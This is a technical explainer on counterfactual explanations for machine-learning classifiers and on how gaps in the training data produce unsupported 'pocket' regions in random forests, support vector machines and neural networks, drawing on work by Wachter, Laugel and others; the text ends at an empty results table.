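# Counterfactual explanations that rest on gaps in a classifier's training data

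## What a counterfactual explanation is and why training data leave gaps

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to an input that would have changed a classifier's decision about it. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "grant the loan" or "refuse the loan". Developers fit its decision rule to past examples with known outcomes, and the fitted rule may contain millions of parameters that no applicant could follow. A counterfactual explanation compares the input with one that would have been classified differently, without describing the rule itself. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of a lender that refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 a year and tells her that she would have got the loan with £45,000.

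They wrote with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation in mind, which they read as giving people no binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. A lender could still offer counterfactuals, since these reveal little about how its system works internally. A person could use them to understand a decision, to contest it, or to learn what to change to get a better decision when applying again. Researchers call this last use recourse.

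A search for the smallest change can end at an input unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The classifier still assigns that input a class, because its rule covers every possible input, but the class may be an accident of how the developers fitted the rule. The applicant then receives an accurate description of the classifier that may not reflect anything about borrowers.

### The search for the nearest change

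A classifier treats an applicant as a list of numbers, such as age, income and years in work. Each number is a feature, and a list of ten features fixes a point in a ten-dimensional feature space. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class, and the surface between regions of different classes is the decision boundary. The factual is the point whose prediction needs explaining. The target class is the one the person would have preferred, and the counterfactual is a nearby point that the classifier assigns to that class.

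Wachter and colleagues find that point by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x').$$

Here $x$ is the factual and $x'$ the candidate counterfactual. The function $f_w$ gives the classifier's score under its fitted weights $w$, and $y'$ is the target score. The squared difference is the loss, which penalizes missing the target, and the distance $d(x,x')$ penalizes moving away from the factual. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the loss counts relative to the distance. In practice they solve for $x'$, then raise $\lambda$ and solve again until the score is close enough to $y'$. They start from several random points, because the search can get stuck in a local minimum, and keep the best result. Unlike training, which adjusts the weights to fit fixed examples, this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the example.

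For the distance they suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, that is, the typical distance of a data point from the median of that feature. Take an applicant aged 24 with an income of £30,000 and three years in work. If the median absolute deviation of income is £10,000, a raise of £15,000 costs her 1.5 units. If that of years in work is eight, twelve more years in work cost 1.5 units as well. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squared ones, also tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few features, which makes them easier to communicate.

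Later papers usually write the problem a little differently. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), gives the exact version as minimising the distance from $x$ to $x'$ subject to the class changing, and the relaxed version as minimising a loss plus $\lambda$ times that distance. Because $\lambda$ now multiplies the distance instead of the loss, a large $\lambda$ favours staying close to the factual, whereas in the 2017 formula it favours reaching the target.

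None of these versions has a term that measures whether a training example lies near $x'$. The 2017 distance uses the data only to compute the median absolute deviation of each feature separately. In one of the paper's experiments, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then searched for the change that would give each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search went outside the normal range of grades, moving one student's grade average from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. Dividing each feature's term by that feature's spread brought the grades back into the normal range. On a second dataset, about diabetes risk, they also restricted every variable to the range found in the training data.

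Repairs of this sort catch an impossible value in a single feature but not an impossible combination of values. Twelve more years in work would give the 24-year-old a fifteen-year career that began at age nine. Each value is ordinary on its own, and the addition counts as exactly as large a change as the £15,000 raise. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that they treated features as independent. They defended this by saying that accurate causal models are hard to build and even harder to explain to lay people. According to *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020), most methods then in use also generated synthetic cases without reference to the training data, so they could produce invalid data points.

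### Why the data cannot fill the space

Suppose a lender records ten features and divides each into ten bins, which splits the feature space into ten billion cells. A million past loans can occupy at most 0.01% of these cells, and fewer if any loans share a cell. Each additional feature multiplies the number of cells by ten, so with fifteen features the same million loans can occupy at most one cell in a billion.

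The figure depends on how many bins each feature is divided into. With two bins per feature there are only 1,024 cells, and a million loans might well reach most of them. Whether a region counts as empty therefore depends on the size of the cells, and the relevant size is the scale on which the classifier's decisions vary. A rule with one flat boundary is unlikely to change unexpectedly between the examples, while a flexible rule can change class several times within a single coarse cell.

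Real borrowers are also spread unevenly over the cells because their features are correlated. For example, older people have had more time to complete an education, and no 24-year-old has worked for thirty years. A larger sample can help fill cells that are empty because the sample is small, but not those that are empty because the combination is impossible.

Because features move together, real examples tend to lie near a part of feature space with fewer dimensions than the space itself, called the data manifold. If income and spending rose in perfect step, every household would lie on a line in the income–spending plane, and one number would be enough to locate it. Images are an extreme case. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, and even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about $10^{236}$ possible images, nearly all of which would look like static.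 The digits that people write occupy a tiny, highly structured part of that space. Many researchers believe that real data generally behave this way, but this is still a hypothesis. Nobody has an exact map of the manifold for loan applicants or for digits, so methods that rely on it have to estimate it.

A gap is a region of feature space with few or no training examples. An artifact is a class assignment in a gap that results from how the developers fitted the model and that no training example supports. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) trace artifacts to fragile models and to the fact that a classifier must return some class even where it had no training examples. They add that returning a class there does not in itself harm prediction, since developers want a classifier to generalise to new cases. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to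 expose artifacts, because test examples usually come from the same population as the training examples and so seldom fall into the gaps.

A search for the nearest counterfactual can visit any point in feature space, and it returns the closest one with the right class. If a small artifact lies nearer to the factual than the region where successful borrowers are, the search returns the artifact. *NICE* (2021), which presents a method for finding counterfactuals, warns that near counterfactuals may end up far from the data manifold, where models predict with high uncertainty. *CounterFlow* (2026) restates the nearest-point objective and also notes that its solution may be improbable under the real distribution of the target class.

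### Valid, plausible and robust

A counterfactual has validity if the classifier really assigns it to the target class. Anyone with access to the classifier can check this by running it on the counterfactual. Plausibility is harder to establish. It is the degree to which a counterfactual fits the distribution of real examples in the target class, and Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, put it formally as

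$$x' \sim p(x \mid y^+),$$

which means that the counterfactual could pass for a draw from the true distribution of inputs in the target class $y^+$. For the loan applicant, as Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, explain, this means that someone who follows the advice should end up with a credit profile similar to those of people who repaid their loans.

The condition on the target class matters because a point can sit in a crowded part of feature space and still have no support, if the people around it all defaulted. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) argues against measuring density over all the data at once, because the dense region may belong to the class the applicant is trying to leave.

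*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple numerical measure of plausibility. It is the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified training example of its class, divided by the distance from that example to its own nearest neighbour in the class. A value around 1 means that the counterfactual lies about as close to the data as the data lie to one another. On a two-dimensional version of the iris flower dataset, two search methods started from the same flower and both produced valid counterfactuals, but their values were 0.82 and 12.98.

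Other authors use "plausible" in other senses. A review of evaluation practice, *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), lists closeness to the factual and to the decision boundary, use of the "right" features (such as those a person can change), fit to the data distribution, and origin in the training data. A counterfactual can be plausible in one sense but not another. For example, advice that a 24-year-old loan applicant be ten years older may fit the data distribution if many 34-year-olds have repaid their loans, but the applicant cannot act on it.

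Counterfactuals also differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that the same optimisation problem yields both, and illustrates the difference with a loan form that asks for the number of pets. An applicant who learns that a higher salary and one fewer outstanding loan would have secured the credit has a counterfactual, while one who gets the credit by claiming two pets that she does not own has an adversarial example. The main difference is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual need not be. Not every adversarial example has to lie in a gap in the training data. In the debate that Freiesleben recounts, some researchers place adversarial examples in improbable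 regions or just outside the data, while others trace them to patterns in the training data that predict the class well but that people do not use.

"Robustness" causes the most confusion, because the literature applies it to both the model and the explanation. Model robustness is how well a classifier's predictions hold when its inputs change slightly. Counterfactual stability is whether a counterfactual keeps its target class when the lender retrains or replaces the model. Jiang and colleagues describe an applicant who is told that an income of £55,000 would suffice, reaches it, and is refused again because the lender has since updated its model. The counterfactual was unstable in this case, even though the model may have been robust both before and after the update.

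Their survey sorts work on "robust" counterfactuals into four groups. Two concern stability in this sense, covering robustness to changes in the model's parameters and robustness across several equally accurate models of the same task. The third covers people carrying out the advice imprecisely, and the fourth covers small differences in the factual, which is the original input. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) belongs to the fourth group. It expressly sets aside the model's own robustness and measures how much the explanation changes when the original input changes. "Stability" is an equally unreliable search term because it also has several meanings. Laugel and colleagues use it for the requirement that neighbouring inputs receive similar explanations, and one published metric named "Counterfactual Stability" scores how high and how even the classifier's output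 is around a counterfactual.

### What to make of a counterfactual in a gap

Suppose the search returns an artifact. The counterfactual is valid, because the lender's present system would grant the loan to anyone who matched it, but Laugel and colleagues regard it as a failure of explanation. They give the example of a physician using a diagnostic tool, for whom an explanation that rests on no existing medical case would be useless and possibly dangerous. Altmeyer and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake. If an explainer uses a second model of the data to make its counterfactuals look realistic, the result may satisfy the reader but misdescribe the classifier. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore put faithfulness, the fit between a counterfactual and what the classifier has learned about the target class, ahead of plausibility.

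Since 2017, researchers have disagreed about whether a counterfactual that lands on an artifact is a bad explanation or a good explanation of a bad model. Both positions have roots in that year's paper by Wachter and colleagues. They modelled their explanations on statements of the form "if $q$ were false, $S$ would not believe $p$", which describe only what $S$ believes, whether or not the belief is true. For example, if someone trusts a colleague because the colleague is a Capricorn, saying so correctly explains the trust, even though the reason is poor. On this view, a counterfactual that exposes a senseless region of the classifier is a good explanation. But Wachter and colleagues also held that a counterfactual must come from a "possible world", a requirement that would rule out many artifacts and that they considered at least as important as closeness to the factual.

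## How classifiers come to behave erratically where data are missing

Training fixes what a classifier does at the training examples and leaves the rest to the form of the model. For $N$ examples $x_i$ with known outcomes $y_i$, the fitting algorithm looks for a rule $f$ that makes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i)\bigr)$$

small, where $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The sum has no term for any point that is not an example. Two rules that agree on all $N$ examples therefore score equally well, however much they differ elsewhere.

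Suppose a lender records income and savings, both in units of £10,000, and every past applicant had savings equal to a year's income. Those with 5 or less of each defaulted, and those with 7 or more repaid. Three rules fit these records perfectly: approve if income plus savings exceeds 12, approve if income exceeds 6, and approve if three times income minus twice savings exceeds 6. Now someone applies with an income of 8 and savings of 3. She fails the first rule but passes the other two. More records of the same kind would not help the lender choose between the rules, because all three would fit those as well.

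The lender's rule depends on the kind of model its developers chose, since each kind fills the gaps differently. Some produce pockets, meaning regions of feature space that the classifier assigns to one class but that are not connected to any correctly classified training example of that class.

### Random forests

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about single features, ending in leaves that each assign a class. The questions cut the feature space into boxes, one for each leaf. A random forest combines many such trees, each fitted to its own random sample of the examples with random subsets of the features, and takes their majority vote.

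Three trees are enough to make a pocket. Let $x_1$ be income and $x_2$ savings. Tree 1 approves if $x_1$ is above 6, and tree 2 approves if $x_2$ is above 6. Tree 3 approves if both are above 6, or if $x_2$ is below 1. The second condition in tree 3 comes from a single applicant at (2, 0.5), whom the lender had approved. He was the only person in that tree's sample with savings below 1, and one split separated him from everyone else. Because his side of the split contained only an approval, the algorithm did not divide it further, so the resulting leaf covers people with savings below 1 at every level of income.

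| Income | Savings | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 6 | below 1 | refuse | refuse | approve | refuse |
| up to 6 | 1 to 6 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| up to 6 | above 6 | refuse | approve | refuse | refuse |
| above 6 | below 1 | approve | refuse | approve | **approve** |
| above 6 | 1 to 6 | approve | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| above 6 | above 6 | approve | approve | approve | **approve** |

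The forest approves people with high incomes and hardly any savings, although no such person appears in the data. Tree 1 votes for them because of high earners who also had large savings, and tree 3 because of one low earner, the man at (2, 0.5). The forest refuses the man himself, since trees 1 and 2 outvote tree 3. The corner with high incomes and low savings is a pocket because a band of refusals, with savings between 1 and 6, separates it from the corner where real borrowers repaid.

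The classifier refuses an applicant at (7, 2), who has an income of £70,000 and savings of £20,000. She could reach the supported corner by raising her savings above 6, a distance of just over 4, or the pocket by cutting them below 1, a distance of just over 1. A search for the nearest counterfactual would return the second change, which means giving up just over half her savings.

Real forests have far more cells than this one. Each cell corresponds to a choice of one leaf from every tree, so $T$ trees with $L$ leaves each allow up to $L^T$ combinations. Many combinations are impossible, for example because one leaf requires savings above 6 and another requires savings below 1. The three trees above have 2, 2 and 4 leaves, which gives 16 combinations, but only the six in the table are possible. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very Fast, Approximate Counterfactual Explanations for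 Decision Forests*, counted the possible cells for forests on several small datasets and found that the number grows exponentially, passing a million with only a few trees.

The number of cells that hold data cannot grow like this, because each data point occupies only one cell. For a breast-cancer dataset with 559 records, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada built a forest of 100 trees with about 52 leaves each, which puts the upper bound on cells above $10^{171}$. Only 337 cells contained a record. On a set of 55,000 handwritten digits, every image had its own cell. In a forest of practical size, nearly every example is alone in a small cell, and the forest classifies points in empty cells by recombining votes that the trees learned elsewhere.

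Most of these empty cells are probably harmless. Moving from one cell to the next usually means crossing one threshold in one tree, which changes at most one vote in a hundred, so an empty cell will often have the same class as an occupied cell beside it. Such a move can flip the class only where the vote is close. Finding an empty cell is therefore much less significant than finding a pocket, and the cell counts do not measure how many pockets a forest has.

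The same geometry holds for boosted trees, which add up the trees' scores instead of counting votes. Blanchart (2021), in *An exact counterfactual-example-based approach to tree-ensemble models interpretability*, describes the decision regions of both kinds of model exactly, as collections of multidimensional boxes with a constant score in each. He calls the nearest counterfactual a "virtual" point because his method computes it from the model's parameters and it usually matches nobody in the training set. To reach the nearest point of a given box, each feature keeps its value if that lies within the box's limits and otherwise moves to the nearer limit. For the applicant at (7, 2), income stays at 7 and savings fall to 1, the edge of the pocket.

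### Support vector machines

A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel scores a point by its closeness to selected training examples, called support vectors. The score is

$$s(x)=\sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}+b,$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ for an approved example and $-1$ for a refused one, $\alpha_i$ is a non-negative weight, and $\gamma$ determines how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. The machine approves when the score is positive. The constant $b$ does not depend on $x$ at all.

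Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest support vector. No exponential in the sum can then exceed $e^{-\gamma r^2}$, which gives

$$\lvert s(x)-b\rvert \;\le\; e^{-\gamma r^2}\sum_i \alpha_i .$$

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as $r$ grows, so the score tends to $b$. Once the right-hand side falls below $\lvert b\rvert$, the score has the same sign as $b$, and every point at that distance or further gets the same class. If the weights add up to 20 and $b$ is 0.1, this happens beyond a distance of about 2.3 when $\gamma$ is 1, and beyond about 1.15 when $\gamma$ is 4. A narrower kernel (larger $\gamma$) lets the model follow the examples more closely, but it also means that $b$ determines the class from a shorter distance.

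In *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016) proved that the positive class occupies a bounded region if and only if $b$ is negative. They were concerned with inputs that belong to none of the known classes, such as a photograph that investigators try to trace to one of several suspects' cameras when another camera took it. With a positive $b$, the classifier would assign such a photograph to a suspect's camera merely because it resembles nothing in the training data. They add that $b$ is sometimes positive and sometimes negative in ordinary use, because it depends on the training data.

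For a lender, a positive $b$ means that the machine approves anyone sufficiently unlike all past applicants. It refuses only people within a bounded region around the examples. For a refused applicant near the outer edge of that region, the nearest approval may lie outside it, away from everyone who ever repaid a loan. If $b$ is negative, the machine approves only people within a bounded region around the examples. Refused applicants then cannot be directed to a distant region of approval, but an approved applicant who asks what would have led to a refusal may get an equally odd answer.

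Laugel and colleagues show both kinds of failure in classifiers trained on two measurements of iris flowers. Their random forest assigned a small square inside one species' region to another species. Their support vector machine made questionable assignments in regions far from any flower. Both classifiers had an accuracy of 0.78 on held-out flowers, so neither problem could be detected from accuracy alone.

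### Neural networks

Many neural networks consist of units that compute a weighted sum $t$ of their inputs and output $\max\{0,t\}$, a function called ReLU. Each unit outputs either zero or its sum. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network is an affine function (linear plus a constant), $f(z)=Vz+a$, with one output score for each class. The network thus divides the feature space into finitely many regions with flat sides and applies a different affine function in each.

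Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed what this implies at a distance. As $\alpha$ grows, the point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a ray. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the score of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$, where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for that class. The class with the largest slope $v_k\cdot x$ eventually has the highest score, and its lead grows linearly with $\alpha$.

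Networks usually turn scores into a confidence with the softmax function, $e^{f_k}/\sum_r e^{f_r}$. If two classes have equal constants and slopes that differ by 0.5, the leading class has a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-0.5\alpha})$, which is 73% at $\alpha=2$, 99.3% at $\alpha=10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha=20$. Hein and colleagues prove that the confidence tends to 1 in almost every direction as $\alpha$ grows, provided no two classes have identical rows in $V$, a condition they consider very weak.

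Far enough from its training data, a ReLU network gives high confidence, so a counterfactual search cannot rely on low confidence to warn that a point lies outside the data. According to Hein and colleagues, neither rescaling the confidences nor declining to classify below a threshold would catch these cases. Requiring a high score for the target class does not prevent the problem either, since the search can obtain such a score by moving away from the data.

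However, the theorem requires features that can grow without bound. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Ages and credit scores are also bounded. The theorem describes confidence and does not predict that the class will keep changing, since each path eventually settles permanently on one class. It also does not cover gaps between groups of examples, where a search for a nearby counterfactual is more likely to end.

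A radial basis function network adds up Gaussian bumps centred on the training examples. Hein and colleagues show that its confidence in each of $K$ classes instead approaches $1/K$ far from the data. The network resembles the support vector machine above, but the version they analyse has no constant $b$, so all its class scores approach zero. It still has a highest-scoring class at almost every point, but its confidences there are so nearly equal that this class means little.

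Hein and colleagues thought it impossible to prevent ReLU networks from being highly confident far from their training data without changing the architecture. They tried to reduce the problem by also training on noise images and penalising confident predictions on them, which lowered confidence on the noise and on some unrelated images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) changes the architecture by adding an extra class to the output. It proves that no such network can become arbitrarily confident far from the data, and that in ReLU networks the extra class comes to dominate the original ones there. A distant point in the extra class would no longer count as an approval, so a counterfactual search would have to look elsewhere. But the guarantee covers only points far from all the data, so the classifier could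 still behave erratically in a gap between two groups of borrowers.

### Two learners without pockets

Logistic regression approves when a weighted sum $w\cdot x+b$ is positive. If $p$ and $q$ are two approved points, any point on the straight line between them has the sum

$$w\cdot\bigl((1-t)p+tq\bigr)+b=(1-t)(w\cdot p+b)+t(w\cdot q+b),\qquad 0\le t\le 1,$$

which is positive because both brackets are positive. The approved region is therefore all in one piece. If it contains even one borrower who repaid, a straight line of approvals joins every approved point to that borrower, and there can be no pocket.

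A counterfactual can still end up far from the data. The third rule from the opening example, three times income minus twice savings, produces one that does. For an applicant at (4, 4), the nearest approval is at about (4.46, 3.69), a distance of 0.55. She would have to earn a little more and save a little less. Yet the closest applicant who actually repaid is at (7, 7), more than four units from that point. Under the rule that adds income to savings, the nearest approval would have been (6, 6), which at least keeps savings equal to income, as in all the past records. When two features move almost in step, the data constrain their joint effect much more than their separate weights, which they barely constrain, so even a simple linear model can lead to strange advice.

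The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each point the class of the closest training example. Suppose $a$ is the example closest to a point $z$, and move from $z$ straight towards $a$. For any position $p$ on the way and any other example $c$, the triangle inequality gives

$$d(p,c)\ \ge\ d(z,c)-d(z,p)\ \ge\ d(z,a)-d(z,p)\ =\ d(p,a).$$

No other example gets closer than $a$ along the way, so the class stays the same. Every point connects to an example of its own class, which is correctly classified because it is its own nearest neighbour.

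With this classifier too, a counterfactual can lie far from any training example. If the only examples are a refusal at (0, 0) and an approval at (10, 0), the nearest counterfactual for the refused applicant lies just past (5, 0), about as far from the approved borrower as from the refused one. A counterfactual may also rest on a single fluke. The man at (2, 0.5), whose approval was outvoted in the forest, would have his own zone of approval under this classifier, and a neighbour could receive advice based on his case alone.

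The proof fails as soon as the classifier uses more than one neighbour. Suppose the applicants lie on a single scale, with approvals at 4 and 6 and refusals at 3.7, 3.8, 6.2 and 6.3, and the classifier follows the majority of the three nearest. A new applicant at 5 is approved because her two closest neighbours were. But the approved applicant at 6 has two refusals among his three nearest (counting himself), so the classifier refuses him, and the same happens at 4. On this part of the scale, the classifier approves only applicants between 4.85 and 5.15, where there are no training examples.

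Laugel and colleagues observe that logistic regression and 1-nearest-neighbour have no pockets "by design", and conclude that the link between pockets and overfitting is not obvious. A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier reproduces every training label, including the mistakes, so it should have many pockets if overfitting alone caused them. But it often predicts poorly, which limits the practical value of having no pockets. In his doctoral thesis, *Interprétabilité locale post-hoc des modèles de classification "boîtes noires"* (2020), Laugel measured how well several classifiers ranked unseen cases, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On German credit data, 1-nearest-neighbour scored 0.55 and a random forest 0.75.

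### How common pockets are

In the thesis, Laugel also compares how often the learners produce pockets. For each test case, Laugel sampled the surrounding points, as far out as the nearest correctly classified example of another class, and checked whether any patch of that class was not connected to a real example. The table gives the share of test cases with at least one pocket in this neighbourhood.

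| Dataset | Random forest | Boosted trees (XGBoost) | k-nearest neighbours | Support vector machine | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (artificial) | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wine | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Boston housing | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| German credit | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Online news | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
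| Recidivism | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The forest averages 0.63 over the six datasets, boosted trees 0.54 and the support vector machine 0.39. Laugel suggests that ensembles do worst because they combine the decisions of many different weak classifiers, which is how the pocket in the three-tree example arose. He offers this as an assumption, and the results in the table do not test it. K-nearest neighbours, which is not an ensemble, also reaches 0.92 on the credit data.

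A high share of cases can be at risk even when a classifier has few pockets. Laugel notes that the 93% of credit applicants at risk may all be near the same one. Pockets also vary widely in size. With forests of 200 trees, Laugel and colleagues estimated that unsupported points made up 26.6% of the opposite class's territory around the average recidivism case, but only 0.05% around the average iris flower. On the recidivism data the standard deviation was 30.8 percentage points, so some people had a large pocket nearby and others had almost none.

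### Why the nearest point so often lies in a pocket

Let $A$ be the part of the target class that connects to real examples and $P$ the pockets. The distance from a factual $x$ to the nearest counterfactual is

$$\min\bigl(d(x,A),\,d(x,P)\bigr),$$

and the size of the pocket does not enter into it. A pocket that covers a millionth of the feature space counts as fully as the region where thousands of borrowers repaid.

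The more pockets a classifier has, the more likely the search for the nearest counterfactual is to end in one. Suppose there are 200 independent pockets, each with a 1% chance of lying closer to the applicant than the supported region does. The chance that at least one does is $1-0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. Real pockets are not independent, since they arise where the model's votes or scores are close, but the search still takes the minimum distance over all of them, and a further pocket can never raise that minimum. People far from the supported region are the most exposed, because there is more room for a pocket to lie closer to them. Laugel and colleagues expect the same pattern in their measurements, where cases far from the decision boundary have wider neighbourhoods to search.

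The three-tree forest has only one pocket, but the advice sends every refused applicant with savings below 3.5, halfway between the thresholds at 1 and 6, into it. For some of them the advice sounds sensible. The man at (2, 0.5) would be told to raise his income above 6, with no indication that this would put him in a region where nobody has ever repaid a loan. Weighting the features differently, for instance by their median absolute deviations, would not help the applicant at (7, 2). Both of her options change only her savings, so one change is about four times as large as the other under any weights.

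A more thorough search also makes the problem worse. On three small datasets, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada compared an exact solver with a search confined to cells that hold data. The average distance to the exact solver's counterfactuals was 0.48 times the average distance to the nearest occupied cell of the target class for breast cancer, 0.47 times for climate simulations and 0.09 times for spam emails. Any counterfactual closer than the nearest occupied cell of the target class must lie in an empty cell. Feature Tweak, an older heuristic that does not guarantee the nearest point, only got down to 0.54 times on the spam data. Not all of these near points are artifacts, because the ordinary boundary between two groups of examples also runs through empty cells. The averages cover only ten cases per dataset, and the exact solver ran out of time on the larger datasets.

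Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) report in *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* that existing methods can reduce the risk of relying on gaps in the training data by returning counterfactuals further from the factual. The applicant then receives safer advice, but she has to change more than the classifier requires.

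## The view that a counterfactual must be connected to training data

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel and colleagues argue that, besides having the right class and lying close to the factual, a counterfactual should connect to a real case that the classifier got right. They are concerned with post-hoc explainers, programs that treat a finished classifier as a black box, submitting inputs and reading off the classes without access to the training data. Such a program gets the answer "approve" both for a point among hundreds of borrowers who repaid and for a point in a pocket, so it cannot tell which answer is supported by training data.

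Suppose an explainer shows the physician in their example that her diagnostic tool would have given another diagnosis if two of the patient's blood values had been different. If the training data include patients with those values, she can compare her patient with them. If no patient ever had that combination, she has no one to compare her patient with, but she might still take the explanation into account when she prescribes a drug. Laugel adds that the problem is worse for counterfactuals than for other explanations, because their main attraction is that they are concrete, and here the concrete case comes from the classifier rather than from a real patient.

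### Four complaints about odd counterfactuals

People object to odd counterfactuals for at least four reasons, which are easy to run together:

- The change is infeasible. Laugel and colleagues imagine a lender that tells a customer she would get credit if she earned a negative amount of money.
- The counterfactual resembles no known case, which is the physician's problem.
- The change alters the prediction but not the real outcome. Freiesleben's applicant who claims two pets gets the loan and is no more likely to repay it.
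- The counterfactual vanishes when the model changes, as it did for the applicant who reached an income of £55,000 after the lender had updated its model.

Connecting a counterfactual to training data directly addresses only its resemblance to known cases, so a connected counterfactual can still have any of the other faults. For instance, the linear rule that approves when three times income minus twice savings exceeds 6 would approve an income of 1 with savings of −2. A straight line of approvals connects that point to a real borrower at (7, 7), but nobody can hold negative savings. Similarly, if many pet owners have repaid their loans, the applicant with two invented pets also resembles known cases. And the lender can still raise its threshold even if many real borrowers earn £55,000.

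### From a path to a chain

A counterfactual $e$ is justified by a training example $a$ if the classifier $f$ classifies $a$ correctly and there is a continuous path $h:[0,1]\to\mathcal X$ through the feature space $\mathcal X$ with

$$h(0)=a,\qquad h(1)=e,\qquad f(h(t))=f(e)\ \text{ for all } t\in[0,1].$$

A continuous path, which need not be straight, connects the real case to the counterfactual without leaving the class.

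Laugel wants a path because the training data represent what the user already knows and trusts. If the classifier labels a real case correctly and its prediction stays the same along the path to the counterfactual, the user can extend her trust from the real case to the counterfactual. This argument assumes that the training data are labeled correctly, which Laugel admits is debatable.

In the three-tree forest, the advice to cut savings below 1 fails this test because every path from the pocket to the borrowers who repaid crosses the band of refusals. The test also requires $a$ to be correctly classified. If the records had included a defaulter with a high income and hardly any savings whom the forest approved by mistake, he would lie inside the pocket but could not justify the advice.

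No program can check every continuous path through a black box, so Laugel and colleagues replace the path with a chain of points $e_0,e_1,\dots,e_N$, where $e_0=e$ and $e_N=a$. Every point in the chain must have the class $f(e)$, and neighbouring points must be less than $\varepsilon$ apart. The points in between need not be training examples. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the chain comes closer to a continuous path. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the chain can cross a region of the wrong class without having a point in it. The band of refusals in the three-tree forest is 5 units wide, so any $\varepsilon$ above 5 would link the pocket to the supported corner, and the advice would count as justified.

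Finding such chains is a standard clustering problem. The algorithm DBSCAN groups points that lie densely together. It uses a radius $\varepsilon$ and a minimum number of points, minPts, that must lie within this radius of a point for it to form the core of a cluster. With minPts set to 2, a single neighbour is enough, and each cluster consists of the points that can be reached from one another in steps of at most $\varepsilon$. So one can sample many points, discard those outside the target class and run DBSCAN on the rest. Two of the remaining points share a cluster exactly when a chain of sampled points joins them. Laugel and colleagues use DBSCAN because fast implementations exist.

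### Measuring the risk around a case

Their first test, Local Risk Assessment, checks for unjustified regions around a case $x$ without using any particular explainer. Because it needs the training data, it is a diagnostic for researchers and developers and could not run inside a post-hoc explainer.

1. Find $a_0$, the closest training example that the classifier correctly assigns to another class, and draw a ball around $x$ that reaches as far as $a_0$. Since $a_0$ is itself a justified counterfactual, nobody needs to look further than this for one.
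2. Sample $n$ points uniformly in the ball, classify them and keep those with the same class as $a_0$.
3. Cluster these points together with $a_0$. Everything in the cluster of $a_0$ is justified.
4. The other clusters may still connect to a training example outside the ball. To find out, take $a_1$, the next closest correctly classified example of that class, sample the layer between the distances of $a_0$ and $a_1$, and attach the new points to the old clusters where they are close enough. Continue outwards with $a_2$, $a_3$ and so on.
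5. Stop when every original cluster has either reached a training example or ceased to grow. Clusters that have ceased to grow are unjustified, as are any that are still growing when the training examples run out.

Let $n_J$ and $n_U$ be the numbers of justified and unjustified points in the original ball. The test gives two scores,

$$S_x=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } n_U>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_x=\frac{n_U}{n_U+n_J}.$$

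$S_x$ records whether there is any unjustified region near the case, and $R_x$ estimates how much of the nearby territory of the other class is unjustified. Because the sampling is random, Laugel and colleagues averaged both scores over ten runs for each case. They trained a random forest of 200 trees on 70% of each dataset and tested it on the other 30%. On the Boston housing data, they also tried a support vector machine to check that the problem was not specific to forests. The last column of the table is the average $R$ divided by the average $S$, which gives the average unjustified share where the test found an unjustified region.

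| Dataset | Cases with an unjustified region nearby (average $S$) | Unjustified share (average $R$) | Standard deviation of $R$ | Average $R$ where $S=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
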